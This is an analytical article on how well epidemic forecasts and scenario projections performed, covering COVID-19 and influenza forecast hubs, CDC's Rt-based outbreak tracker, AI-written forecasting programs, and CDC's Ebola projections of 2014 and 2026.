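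Schienle and colleagues found that the intervals had good coverage overall, despite the missed peak. Both can be true because most weeks are not near a peak. For example, if a quarter of weeks are difficult to forecast, and 95% intervals contain the outcome in only 50% of those weeks but 98% of the others, overall coverage is 86%.

The German ensemble was among the best forecasts but did not consistently beat the individual models. In an earlier study, *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, 13 teams made forecasts for ten weeks in the autumn of 2020. Their ensemble had good coverage but also did not clearly beat the individual models. The ensemble had a clearer advantage in RespiCast, a hub covering 26 European countries. Over the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25, it beat both the baseline and the individual models in most countries and forecasting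 rounds, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025). The difference may be because ensembles help mainly by avoiding very bad forecasts, which matters more across many countries than in one.

Some evaluators now score the trend as well as the numbers. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts of influenza and COVID-19 admissions using WIS per head of population for the counts and a separate score for the predicted direction. They also compared ensembles with and without each model. This comparison matters because an ensemble can benefit from a mediocre model whose errors differ from the others' and gain little from a good model that nearly duplicates another.

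### What the COVID-19 Forecast Hub found

The largest body of evidence comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which began collecting forecasts in the spring of 2020. Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 27 models that regularly predicted weekly deaths in the 50 states. About two thirds beat the baseline, and the ensemble was the most consistently accurate. Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, and were three to five times as large at 20 weeks as at one week.

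In the 2021–22 and 2022–23 FluSight seasons, most influenza models also had worse scores and lower 95% interval coverage the further ahead they predicted. A model's rank can therefore depend on which horizons the organisers include in the average score.

Deaths are easier to predict than cases, because people who will die in the next two or three weeks have often already tested positive. Case forecasts have no equally good early signal. Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made by 24 teams between August 2020 and December 2021 for one to four weeks ahead. Most models beat the baseline and ensembles did best, but forecasts were least accurate when cases were rising or falling quickly. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the reported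 case counts fell within the forecasts' 95% intervals.

Better software alone probably can't solve this, because the recent data at the start of a wave look much like an ordinary fluctuation. A model that treats every small rise as the start of a wave will raise many false alarms. Wider intervals would have contained more of the outcomes, but they would have scored worse in all the weeks when nothing unusual happened. Lopez and colleagues advise people who use case forecasts to also consult other indicators.

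Forecasts also improved on the baseline more for states than for counties, where counts are smaller and chance matters more. Forecasts were therefore least reliable for small counties, even when the national forecast was good.

### Judging a projection whose scenario did not happen

A scenario projection can be wrong because of its assumptions, its model or both. To separate the two, Howerton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, identified which scenarios had stayed close to reality, and for how long, then assessed the projections for those weeks. When the assumptions were valid, the ensemble was more reliable than any single model, and its coverage was close to the stated level. The scenarios typically held for only a few months, so these results are evidence about the models and not about how well anyone could predict a whole year.

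That hub combined its models differently from FluSight. If half the models give a 95% interval of 100 to 200 admissions and the other half give 300 to 400, taking the median of each end produces 200 to 300, a range that has a low probability under every model. Howerton and colleagues studied an ensemble that pools the probabilities instead, which gives a range of roughly 100 to 400. This preserves the disagreement between models, which is often large in projections months ahead.

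Modellers can also judge a projection by rerunning the original model with the conditions that did occur. If the new run matches the data, the error probably came from the original assumptions about those conditions. This works only if the modellers change nothing else, so they should save the code and settings in advance. Neither method can directly test the difference between two scenarios, such as the number of admissions a vaccination campaign would prevent, because at most one of the scenarios happens.

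In August 2025, CDC projected the 2025–26 COVID-19 season under two scenarios, one with a new variant that partly escaped immunity and one without. No such variant had become common by May 2026, so the second scenario is the one to compare with what happened. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* concludes that the projections overestimated the height of the peak. Even the scenario without the variant was too high, which the variant's absence cannot explain. CDC offers several other explanations, including immunity from a large summer wave, milder illness and less testing in hospitals, but the admissions data can't show how much each contributed.

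The same evaluation describes the projected timing as useful. In both scenarios the median projected peak was 10 January 2026, and admissions actually peaked about a week earlier. But the previous winter's peak came in the week ending 4 January 2025. Repeating that date would have been slightly more accurate, so projected peak dates need to be compared with a baseline, just as weekly counts do.

CDC had also issued a broader outlook based on expert judgement:

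| Peak weekly admissions per 100,000 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change | CDC's expectation in August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 | 4.2 | 2.0 | −52% | Within 20% of the previous peak, or higher |
| RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) | 3.9 | 3.0 | −23% | Within 20% |
| COVID-19, influenza and RSV combined | 19.5 | 16.6 | −15% | Within 20% |

The combined prediction was right even though the COVID-19 prediction was badly wrong, because influenza made up most of the combined peak. CDC describes the fall in RSV as approximately 20% and counts it as consistent with the outlook, but the fall calculated from the rounded rates is just outside the predicted range. The RSV peak also came about seven weeks later in the season than the year before. The correct combined prediction would have been little help to a hospital that needed to know when its children's wards would fill up.

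### Mechanistic, statistical and machine-learning models

Hubs let researchers compare calibrated simulations with models that do not represent transmission. Mechanistic models, such as SIR and agent-based models, simulate infections. Statistical models extend patterns in past data, and machine-learning models learn more flexible patterns, often from many places and seasons at once.

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no type of model was consistently the best. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones in the seasons when teams predicted doctors' visits for flu-like illness, but there was no consistent difference in the more recent seasons, when teams predicted hospital admissions. Ensembles did better overall.

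Representing transmission gives little advantage over the next two weeks because most of the useful information is in the current level and trend, which every type of model can use. A mechanistic model gains an advantage if it correctly estimates how many people are still susceptible or how a school holiday will change contacts, but early data are often insufficient to estimate either. If those estimates are poor, including the mechanism can make the forecast worse.

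The change of target may also have removed an advantage of statistical models. Forecasters had many seasons of data on flu-like illness, but when FluSight switched to hospital admissions in 2021–22, they had only a short record of admissions in the new format. The short record is also a problem for machine-learning models, which usually need more data.

These comparisons provide little evidence about long-range scenarios. A statistical model fitted only to data without a vaccination campaign cannot estimate the effect of one, whereas a mechanistic model can at least calculate the effect of an assumed level of vaccine protection. The comparisons also do not separate the type of model from the skill of the team that built it, so a statistical model may outscore a simulation because it was maintained more carefully.

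### Forecasting programs written by AI

In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Aygün and colleagues at Google applied an AI system to the same task. A language model writes a forecasting program, tests it on past data and rewrites it many times, while a search algorithm selects which versions to develop further. The system also combined ideas from existing hub models into new hybrids. It produces ordinary forecasting software that people can read and run without the language model.

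For COVID-19 admissions in the 2024–25 season, the AI-written forecasts had an average WIS of 26, about 10% better than the official hub ensemble's 29. The system chose the program for each block of weeks by its score on the previous block, so the choice did not use results from the weeks being forecast.

Aygün and colleagues also compared many strategies over a shorter period, and 14 beat the official ensemble. Ten of these were hybrids of existing models, two came from a research agent, one from another AI system for scientists, and one was a copy of a submitted model. Each strategy made 624 forecasts, covering 52 jurisdictions and four horizons from only three starting dates. Since epidemics in neighbouring states usually rise and fall together, these forecasts provide much less information than 624 independent tests. A strategy suited to those weeks could do well in this comparison and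 then poorly at the next turning point.

The season-long test was retrospective, whereas the hub's teams made their forecasts before the outcomes were known. Revised data could give a program an advantage in such a test. Suppose hospitals had reported 400 admissions by the deadline and later corrected the figure to 480. A program given the corrected figure would have data on a rise that the original teams could not see. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) is about this problem. To avoid it, researchers have to give the program the figures as they stood on each date. A language model's training data might also include information about the season, which could influence the programs it writes.

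Submitting forecasts to a hub before the outcome is known removes both problems. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (2026) moves in this direction by using an AI-guided search of this kind to forecast several diseases in advance. The weeks around a peak will be the most informative in such a test. A 10% improvement in the average score would be much more valuable if it came from late December than from quiet weeks in April.

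### The CDC tool launched in October 2026

In October 2026, news outlets reported that CDC had launched a website that could predict outbreaks. WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026) reported that, according to the agency, the tool identifies state-level peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches, and community-level peaks up to a week and a half earlier. "Identifies" could mean that the tool predicts a peak before it happens or recognises one sooner afterwards.

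CDC's pages support the second meaning. *CDC launches new respiratory virus tracker to predict local outbreaks* (Halliburton, 2026) links to CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)*, which gives the probability that infections are currently growing but no dates for future peaks. CDC explains there that Rₜ, the effective reproduction number, can show whether the current trend is up, down or flat. The page labels infections as "growing" if the probability that Rₜ exceeds 1 is above 90%, "likely growing" from 75 to 90%, "not changing" from 25 to 75%, and "likely declining" or "declining" below that.

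CDC's *Behind the Model* describes the method. The model starts with daily visits to emergency departments and estimates how many recent visits hospitals have yet to report. It then projects visits for the next two weeks and shifts the whole series back in time, because people visit an emergency department some days after infection. This gives an estimate of current infections, from which the model calculates

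Rₜ = Iₜ / [ω₁Iₜ₋₁ + ω₂Iₜ₋₂ + ω₃Iₜ₋₃ + …]

where Iₜ is the number of new infections on day t and ω₁, ω₂ and so on are the shares of transmission that happen one, two or more days after a person's own infection. The tool therefore does contain a short forecast, but uses it to work out what is happening now. People infected today will appear in the visit data only next week.

This shift explains part of the claimed gain. CDC's average delays add up to about 8 days from infection to emergency visit for COVID-19, 5 for influenza and 10 for RSV, so infections peak that much earlier than visits. Correcting for late reports saves more time, especially compared with waiting for several weeks of falling counts. The size of the gain is hard to check because neither of CDC's two pages contains the figure of two to three weeks or identifies the earlier approaches it refers to.

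CDC tested an earlier version during the summer COVID-19 wave of 2024. *Detection of Real-Time Changes in Direction of COVID-19 Transmission* (Richard, Susswein and colleagues, 2024) found that it detected the rise early. On 10 May, New Mexico had received reports of 99 visits for the past week, down from 130 in the reports a week before. The tool still correctly classified infections as growing. Late reports eventually raised that week's total to 141.

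The tool was less helpful at the peak. Nationally, the share of emergency visits due to COVID-19 reached 2.6% in the figures published on 30 August. A week later the tool indicated a decline, but by then the reported share had already fallen to 2.3%. In New Mexico, too, the first "declining" label appeared on 6 September, when reported visits had dropped from 489 to 304 in a week. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that the tool gave no early indication of this decline. The label was still useful because it confirmed that the drop was real and not caused by late reports.

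CDC has since replaced the statistical method. In the 2024–25 season, the new one predicted visits a week ahead at least as well as the old one. It also shares information between neighbouring areas according to how many people commute between them, which makes local estimates possible where numbers are small. CDC began publishing these local trends in June 2026.

In the week of the news reports, the tool estimated a probability of more than 99% that influenza infections were growing in Missouri. This estimate covered only current growth, so it could not be used to tell whether the peak was three weeks or three months away.

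## The Ebola projections of 2014 and 2026

CDC has projected the course of two large Ebola outbreaks several months ahead, in West Africa in 2014 and in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in 2026. Such outbreaks are rare, so forecasters have few chances to test their models, whereas influenza forecasters can test theirs every winter. Health workers also miss many Ebola cases. Judging either projection requires estimating how many cases went unreported and how much the response reduced transmission.

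### A spreadsheet for Liberia and Sierra Leone

By the end of August 2014, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 2,914 Ebola cases. In September, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues) projected how many more would follow. It used EbolaResponse, a compartmental model in an Excel spreadsheet. In the model, symptoms begin about six days after infection, and patients are then infectious for six days, including any time between death and a traditional burial, when relatives may touch the body.

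The spreadsheet divides patients into three groups: those in hospitals or Ebola treatment units, those at home or in the community with precautions such as safe burial, and those at home without effective isolation. On average, patients in the first two groups infect fewer than one other person each. Meltzer and colleagues adjusted each group's share of patients and daily risk of transmission, along with the number of imported cases, until the simulated curve resembled the reported one. They judged the fit by eye. Different combinations of these numbers could have produced much the same curve but implied different benefits from moving patients into treatment units.

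Meltzer and colleagues estimated the calibration factor from hospital beds. They used the model, fitted to reported cases, to predict how many beds Ebola patients would occupy on 28 August, and compared this with experts' estimates of the beds in use. If the model predicts 100 occupied beds and patients occupy 250, there are presumably 2.5 times as many cases as reported. The ratio for Liberia was about 2.5, and they applied it to Sierra Leone too. They warn that this method may not account for patients whom full treatment units turned away. Once every bed is full, the number in use stops rising with the epidemic, so the factor comes out too low.

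The main projection assumed no additional interventions and no change in behaviour:

| Total for both countries by | Reported cases | All cases, after correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 September 2014 | 8,000 | 21,000 |
| 20 January 2015 | 550,000 | 1.4 million |

The widely reported figure of 1.4 million comes more from assumed growth than from the correction for unreported cases. Cases were doubling about every 20 days, so they double about six times between the two dates in the table. Multiplying by 2.5 to correct for unreported cases has the same effect as 26 more days of growth.

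Meltzer and colleagues also projected the effect of a strong response. If about 70% of patients were in treatment units or in settings with reduced transmission by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January. In a second set of scenarios, they varied the date when treatment units began to expand. If expansion began on 23 September, reported cases would peak at 1,335 a day. If it began a month later, the peak would be 4,178. If it began on 22 November, reported cases would reach 10,184 a day by 20 January and might keep rising, because the expansion would take until February.

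West Africa had about 21,000 reported cases by mid-January, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *CDC's top disease modeler courts controversy* (2015). The projection of 550,000 reported cases was 26 times too high. Many critics compared the reported count with the projection of 1.4 million, but that figure included unreported cases. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) explains that CDC had by then lowered its calibration factor to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone and Guinea. With those factors, the true total would have been about 32,000 to 42,000.

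### Failed or self-defeating?

Peter Piot, who helped discover the Ebola virus, objected as soon as the projection appeared. In the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Expert reaction to Centers for Disease Control (CDC) estimate* (2014), he called it "not a useful estimate", because there were too many unknowns to predict cases four months ahead and nobody should assume that the response would have no effect. In Popular Science's *Why The Ebola Epidemic Is (So Far) Less Devastating Than Scientists Predicted*, Meltzer replied to such criticism that the projection had assumed nothing would change and that "we very much hoped that we would be wrong".

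Meltzer is right that the January count alone can't refute a scenario whose assumptions did not come true. But some defenders also credit the projection with preventing the outcome it described. That is true only if the projection prompted the response and the response caused most of the shortfall.

Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues report in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* (2016) that CDC's leaders and US officials recommended a rapid increase in aid on the basis of the projection and other information, including a United Nations assessment of needs. By March 2015, ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion, nearly half of it from the United States. But the September 2014 report already mentions recent commitments by the US government and international organisations, so its publication can't have prompted them. Earlier internal versions might have done so, because CDC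 had set up its modelling group on 4 August. The account also comes from the modellers, and it gives no way to separate the effect of their figures from that of the alarming news from Monrovia.

The 2016 paper cites a modelled estimate that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented 9,097 cases in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October. Liberia's weekly cases were falling before most of the treatment units built by the United States had opened, so much of the early decline must have come from existing units, safer burials and the precautions people took themselves. In January 2015, CDC cited both "significant behavioral change" and the new facilities to explain the decline.

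The error in the projection's first month gives a rough estimate of how much of the total error was unrelated to the later response. The model projected 8,000 reported cases by 30 September, about 30% more than the roughly 6,200 that the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted in the two countries by then. It was too early for new treatment units to explain much of the difference. If a constant error in the growth rate was responsible, the projection would have been about three times the reported count by 20 January. It was actually 26 times the count, so most of the error arose because growth slowed further and then reversed. WHO made a similar early error. According to Popular Science, it expected more than 20,000 cases by the beginning of November, when the real number was closer to 13,000. Overwhelmed health workers may also have missed more cases that autumn, which would make both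 forecasts look worse than they were.

Critics also blamed the methods. Jef Akst, writing in *The Scientist* in 2015, quoted the view that the forecasts failed "not only because of the successful intervention". One problem was the use of cumulative counts, which King and colleagues showed produces intervals that are far too narrow. This doesn't explain the high central figure, but it does affect how confident the projection looked. Meltzer and colleagues gave only one range, 550,000 to 1.4 million, which covered uncertainty about under-reporting but not about growth. They also wrote that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, yet theirs extended almost five months beyond the data.

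CDC's scenario with a strong response was more accurate. In it, 25% of Liberian patients were in treatment units from late September, and another 30% were in other settings with reduced transmission. CDC later estimated the real shares that autumn at about 20% and 35%. The epidemic then declined rapidly in the scenario, as it did in Liberia, while Sierra Leone took longer to control its epidemic. CDC's model was therefore useful for showing that isolating most patients could end the epidemic, but much less useful for predicting how many people would fall ill if nobody acted.

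### The Bundibugyo model of June 2026

On 15 May 2026, the DRC and Uganda declared outbreaks of Ebola disease caused by the Bundibugyo virus, for which there was no approved vaccine or treatment. The outbreaks were centred in Ituri, a northeastern DRC province with an active armed conflict. Three weeks later, CDC published new scenarios in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026).

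They used a branching process. Its supplement, *Model parameters and assumptions for branching process model of Ebola disease outbreak*, gives the values behind each step:

1. One person catches the virus from an animal.
2. The program draws the number of people that person infects from a negative binomial distribution, which allows a few people to cause much of the spread. The mean is typically 2.87, but the program cancels any transmission scheduled after recovery, which brings R0 down to about 2.5.
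3. Each newly infected person develops symptoms after 5.7 to 11.3 days and can then infect others in the same way.
4. About a third of infected people die, 9 to 11.4 days after their symptoms begin.
5. The simulation stops when the chain of infections dies out or reaches 5,000 deaths.

Mooring and colleagues ran simulations until they had 500 outbreaks that reached a chosen number of deaths by 24 May and had their first death by 24 April. The method resembles approximate Bayesian computation, except that it matches one total and one date instead of a whole curve. Because the DRC had reported 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths by 24 May, they repeated the procedure for totals of 50, 100 and 200. The typical start date of the outbreak was 19 February for 50 deaths and 29 January for 200.

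A single total gives little information about how fast an outbreak is growing, because a fast outbreak that began in March and a slow one that began in January can both reach 50 deaths on the same day. The R0 values in the 500 accepted simulations were therefore almost the same as those the team had put in, with a median of 2.51. Those inputs came from earlier Ebola outbreaks, and the 2026 data barely influenced the R0 estimate.

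From 24 May, the program isolated 20%, 50%, 70% or 95% of people with symptoms, on average two days after the symptoms began. People in isolation infected nobody. If isolation were immediate, the effective reproduction number would be R0 × (1 − q), where q is the share isolated. The delay makes it slightly higher. With 50 deaths by 24 May, the runs gave these results for 22 August:

| Patients isolated | R0 × (1 − q) for R0 = 2.51 | Runs with at least 20,000 cases | Runs with at least 4,000 deaths |
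| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.0 | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | 0.75 | 1% | 3% |

At 70% isolation, 94% of runs stayed below 10,000 cases, and at 95% isolation, all of them did. The outbreak's starting size mattered almost as much as isolation. With 200 deaths by 24 May, 42% of runs reached 10,000 cases even at 70% isolation, because far more people were already infected when isolation began.

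CDC presented these results more cautiously than those of 2014. It gave probabilities for several outcomes instead of one very large total, and projected only three months ahead. "A scenario is not a forecast," Jason Asher, the head of CDC's forecasting centre, told reporters in CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026).

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) reviewed the model twelve days later in *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026) and objected that an R0 of 2.51 was high for this virus. An earlier Bundibugyo outbreak in the DRC had an estimated R0 of 1.37, with a 95% interval of 0.85 to 2.02. The choice greatly affects the scenarios, because an outbreak with an R0 of 2.51 starts to shrink only when isolation prevents 60% of transmission, compared with 27% for an R0 of 1.37.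 ECDC also noted that the model left out the precautions people take when they see others falling ill, and concluded that CDC may have overestimated the number of infections.

The growth in confirmed cases suggests a value between the two. The DRC had 363 confirmed cases on 2 June. By 22 August, the last day of CDC's projection, it had 5,514, with 2,642 deaths, according to ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), from a European society of infectious-disease specialists. Confirmed cases thus doubled about every 21 days. If people pass on the virus about 15 days after catching it, as in CDC's model, each case infected

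e^(0.034 × 15) ≈ 1.7

others on average. An R0 of 2.51 with a third of transmission prevented would produce this effective reproduction number, and so would an R0 of 1.7 with none prevented. If testing expanded over the summer, some of the growth came from better detection and the real figure was lower.

### How many cases there really were

With 5,514 cases, the outbreak was far smaller than the 20,000 in most of CDC's runs at 20% isolation. But CDC's model counts everyone who is infected, and the official total counts only people with a positive laboratory test. Several groups tried to estimate the difference:

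| Date in 2026 | Source | Estimated true size | Official count used | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 May | Imperial College London | 400 to 800 cases | 336 suspected | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| 20 May | Imperial College London and WHO | 400 to 900 cases | 516 suspected | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| 13 June | Epiforecasts | 2,321 to 8,011 infections | 782 confirmed | 3.0 to 10.2 |
| August | Africa CDC | 10,000 to 15,000 cases | 5,105 confirmed | 2.0 to 2.9 |

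The ratios in the last column are not directly comparable, so they don't show that detection got worse in June and then improved. The May ratios divide the estimate by suspected cases, some of whom did not have Ebola. On 20 May the DRC had eight confirmed cases, so dividing the same estimate by confirmed cases gives a ratio between 50 and 113. The June estimate also counts infected people who had no symptoms yet and so were very unlikely to be in the official figures.

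Imperial College London's *Imperial researchers estimate scale of Ebola outbreak in DRC* (2026) describes the two methods used for both May estimates. One method estimates cases from deaths. If a third of patients die, about ten days after their symptoms begin, the 88 deaths reported by 16 May imply that about 267 people had fallen ill by 6 May. That total would reach about 440 by 16 May if cases double every two weeks, or about 720 if they double every week. The result also depends on how many deaths were missed or wrongly attributed to Ebola.

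The other method uses travellers. If E infected travellers turn up in a neighbouring country, m is the share of people who cross the border each day, and d is the number of days during which an infection could come to light there, then

total cases ≈ E / (m × d)

Uganda had found two infected travellers from Ituri. If, for illustration, one person in 2,500 crosses the border each day and an infection is detectable for ten days, two travellers imply 500 cases. Because two is such a small count, chance alone makes it compatible with anything from about 60 to 1,800 cases.

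McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026), who updated the estimate on 20 May, write that the agreement between the methods strengthens their conclusion that many cases were going undetected. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because a method with such a wide range will agree with almost any other. The modelling group Epistorm also based its estimate on the two travellers. ECDC reports that this estimate was 1.16 times the reported number of cases, with a range of 0.4 to 2.7, which is compatible with no under-reporting.

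Another weakness of the traveller method is that it assumes infected people cross the border as often as everyone else and stay long enough to be diagnosed. Border data in Oxford Martin School's *Estimating the size of an Ebola outbreak* (2026) show that 65% of trips from the affected provinces to Uganda lasted less than a day and 91% lasted a week or less. Many infected travellers would have gone home before being diagnosed, so the outbreak could have been larger than the simple formula suggests. But the people diagnosed in Uganda had gone there for medical care, and if illness makes people more likely to travel, two travellers imply fewer cases. Kim, Mills and Donnelly (2026), in *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic*, adjusted the method for both effects and got substantially different results, which they present as an upper bound on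 the likely number of cases.

By June there was enough data for a more complete model. The Epiforecasts group, which includes researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, fitted one model to suspected and confirmed cases and deaths in the DRC and to exported cases and deaths in Uganda. Its estimate of R0 still ranged from 1.29 to 3.06, which includes both CDC's value and the one ECDC cited.

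In August, Yap Boum of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) said that health workers were detecting "only 30-40% of cases" (Cullinan, 2026, *Ebola Outbreak May Be Three Times The Official Size*). One reason was that Bundibugyo patients rarely bleed, so their illness looks like many others. At that detection rate, 5,105 confirmed cases imply about 12,800 to 17,000 true cases, somewhat more than Africa CDC's range of 10,000 to 15,000. The 5,514 cases of 22 August imply about 14,000 to 18,000. Boum attributed the rate to "various experts and academics", so it may rest on models like the ones above and shouldn't count as a separate measurement.

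Deaths provide a rough check on this figure. If a third of patients die, the 2,642 deaths by 22 August imply that about 8,000 people had fallen ill by about ten days earlier. Confirmed cases rose by 18% in those ten days, from the 4,665 in WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), so the total by 22 August would be about 9,500. Using CDC's range for the share of patients who die, 19.5 to 48.1%, the total could be anywhere from 6,500 to 16,000. All these estimates are too low if officials missed deaths, which they probably did.

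### How many patients were isolated

On 5 June, reporters asked Satish Pillai, who led the CDC's response, which of the four scenarios matched the situation. He could not give a percentage but thought it was towards the lower end. Nobody seems to have measured the percentage directly since, but the August figures allow a rough upper limit.

Responders can isolate only the patients they find, so if they found 30 to 40% of cases, they isolated at most that share. Many of the patients they found never entered an Ebola treatment centre. Boum said that 97% of the previous week's deaths had occurred in the "community", a category that includes ordinary clinics and hospitals. About 48% of confirmed patients had died. If the 97% applied to confirmed deaths throughout the summer, nearly half of confirmed patients died outside treatment centres. Even if every survivor was isolated promptly, responders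 would then have isolated only about 16 to 21% of all cases.

That is close to CDC's lowest scenario. The estimate could be too low if ordinary hospitals isolated patients effectively, or if one bad week was not typical. It could be too high because CDC's model requires isolation about two days after symptoms begin, and many survivors probably arrived later. Contact tracing gives no reason to expect early isolation. According to Boum, responders had traced only about 16% of patients' contacts, and ESCMID reports that many cases had no link to a known chain of transmission.

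### Comparing the scenarios with the outcome

The same 5,514 confirmed cases can make CDC's model look too pessimistic, too optimistic or about right. The percentages below are for the runs that started from 50 deaths:

| Patients isolated in reality | If there were about 5,500 cases | If there were 14,000 to 18,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Probably too pessimistic: 15% of runs stayed below 10,000 | Somewhat pessimistic: 20% of runs ended between 10,000 and 20,000, and 65% higher |
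| 70% | About right: 94% of runs stayed below 10,000 | Too optimistic: 5% of runs ended between 10,000 and 20,000 |

The evidence favours the upper right cell, because isolation was probably near 20% and the true total was well above the confirmed one. In that case, the outcome was lower than in most runs but not surprisingly low. The death counts support the same conclusion. In 69% of the runs, at least 4,000 people died, and the real number would have reached 4,000 if officials had confirmed only two thirds of the deaths. The model looks more pessimistic when the runs start from 100 deaths, since 76% of those runs reached 20,000 cases.

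An R0 that was too high, as ECDC had warned, would explain the difference, and so would precautions people took on their own. These explanations are hard to separate using case counts. A strong official response is a less likely explanation than in 2014, because isolation seems to have stayed near the lowest level CDC considered. CDC could narrow the possibilities by rerunning the June model with the best estimates of isolation for each month and changing nothing else.

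Other forecasters expected far too few cases. The community on the forecasting site Metaculus predicted 187 deaths in Ituri by 31 May, but the result was 301 (Metaculus, *How many deaths will be attributed to the 2026 Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak*, 2026). In early June, the site's forecast was 1,442 confirmed cases by 1 September and 3,680 by the end of the outbreak. The DRC had passed the second figure by 12 August. Unlike CDC's scenarios, these were forecasts of confirmed cases, so under-reporting can't explain the error, because it would have made the forecasts look too high. A health ministry that had planned for CDC's 20% scenario would have prepared for too many patients, but one that had relied on Metaculus would have run out of beds in July or August.

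### The outbreak after August

In September, the DRC's health minister said that the outbreak was under control, and officials claimed that it had passed its peak. IFLScience's *Record-Breaking Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak "Still Serious" And Not Fully Controlled* (2026) reports that WHO and Africa CDC disagreed. The highest weekly count up to mid-August was 579 cases, in the week of 3 to 9 August. By 2 December, WHO had reported a total of 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths. That total implies an average of about 480 new cases a week since 22 August. Reported cases may therefore have peaked, but they stayed close to the peak for months, and 44 health zones still had active transmission in December.

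This long plateau also shows why CDC was right to stop its projection after three months. If confirmed cases had kept doubling every 21 days, there would have been about 170,000 by 2 December. A branching process with constant isolation can't produce a plateau unless its effective reproduction number is almost exactly 1. A shortage of susceptible people, the usual explanation, is implausible here because even 40,000 infections would be a small share of the population of Ituri and North Kivu, the two provinces with over 90% of recent cases. More likely, people and responders became more careful where cases rose and less careful where cases fell, while the virus spread to new areas.

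The true total remains unknown. If health workers were still detecting 30 to 40% of cases, the 12,550 reported cases would imply a total of about 31,000 to 42,000. Detection may have improved, since responders followed up 79 to 84% of known contacts each week in October and November, but that percentage excludes unlisted contacts. The death count is also incomplete. In late November, Daily Sabah's *Ebola death toll in Congo far higher than official figures suggest* (2026), a Reuters report, described gravediggers in Bunia, the capital of Ituri, burying far more people than the official Ebola death count could explain. Some of those buried will have died of other causes, so the burials can't supply a new calibration factor without tests on the bodies.
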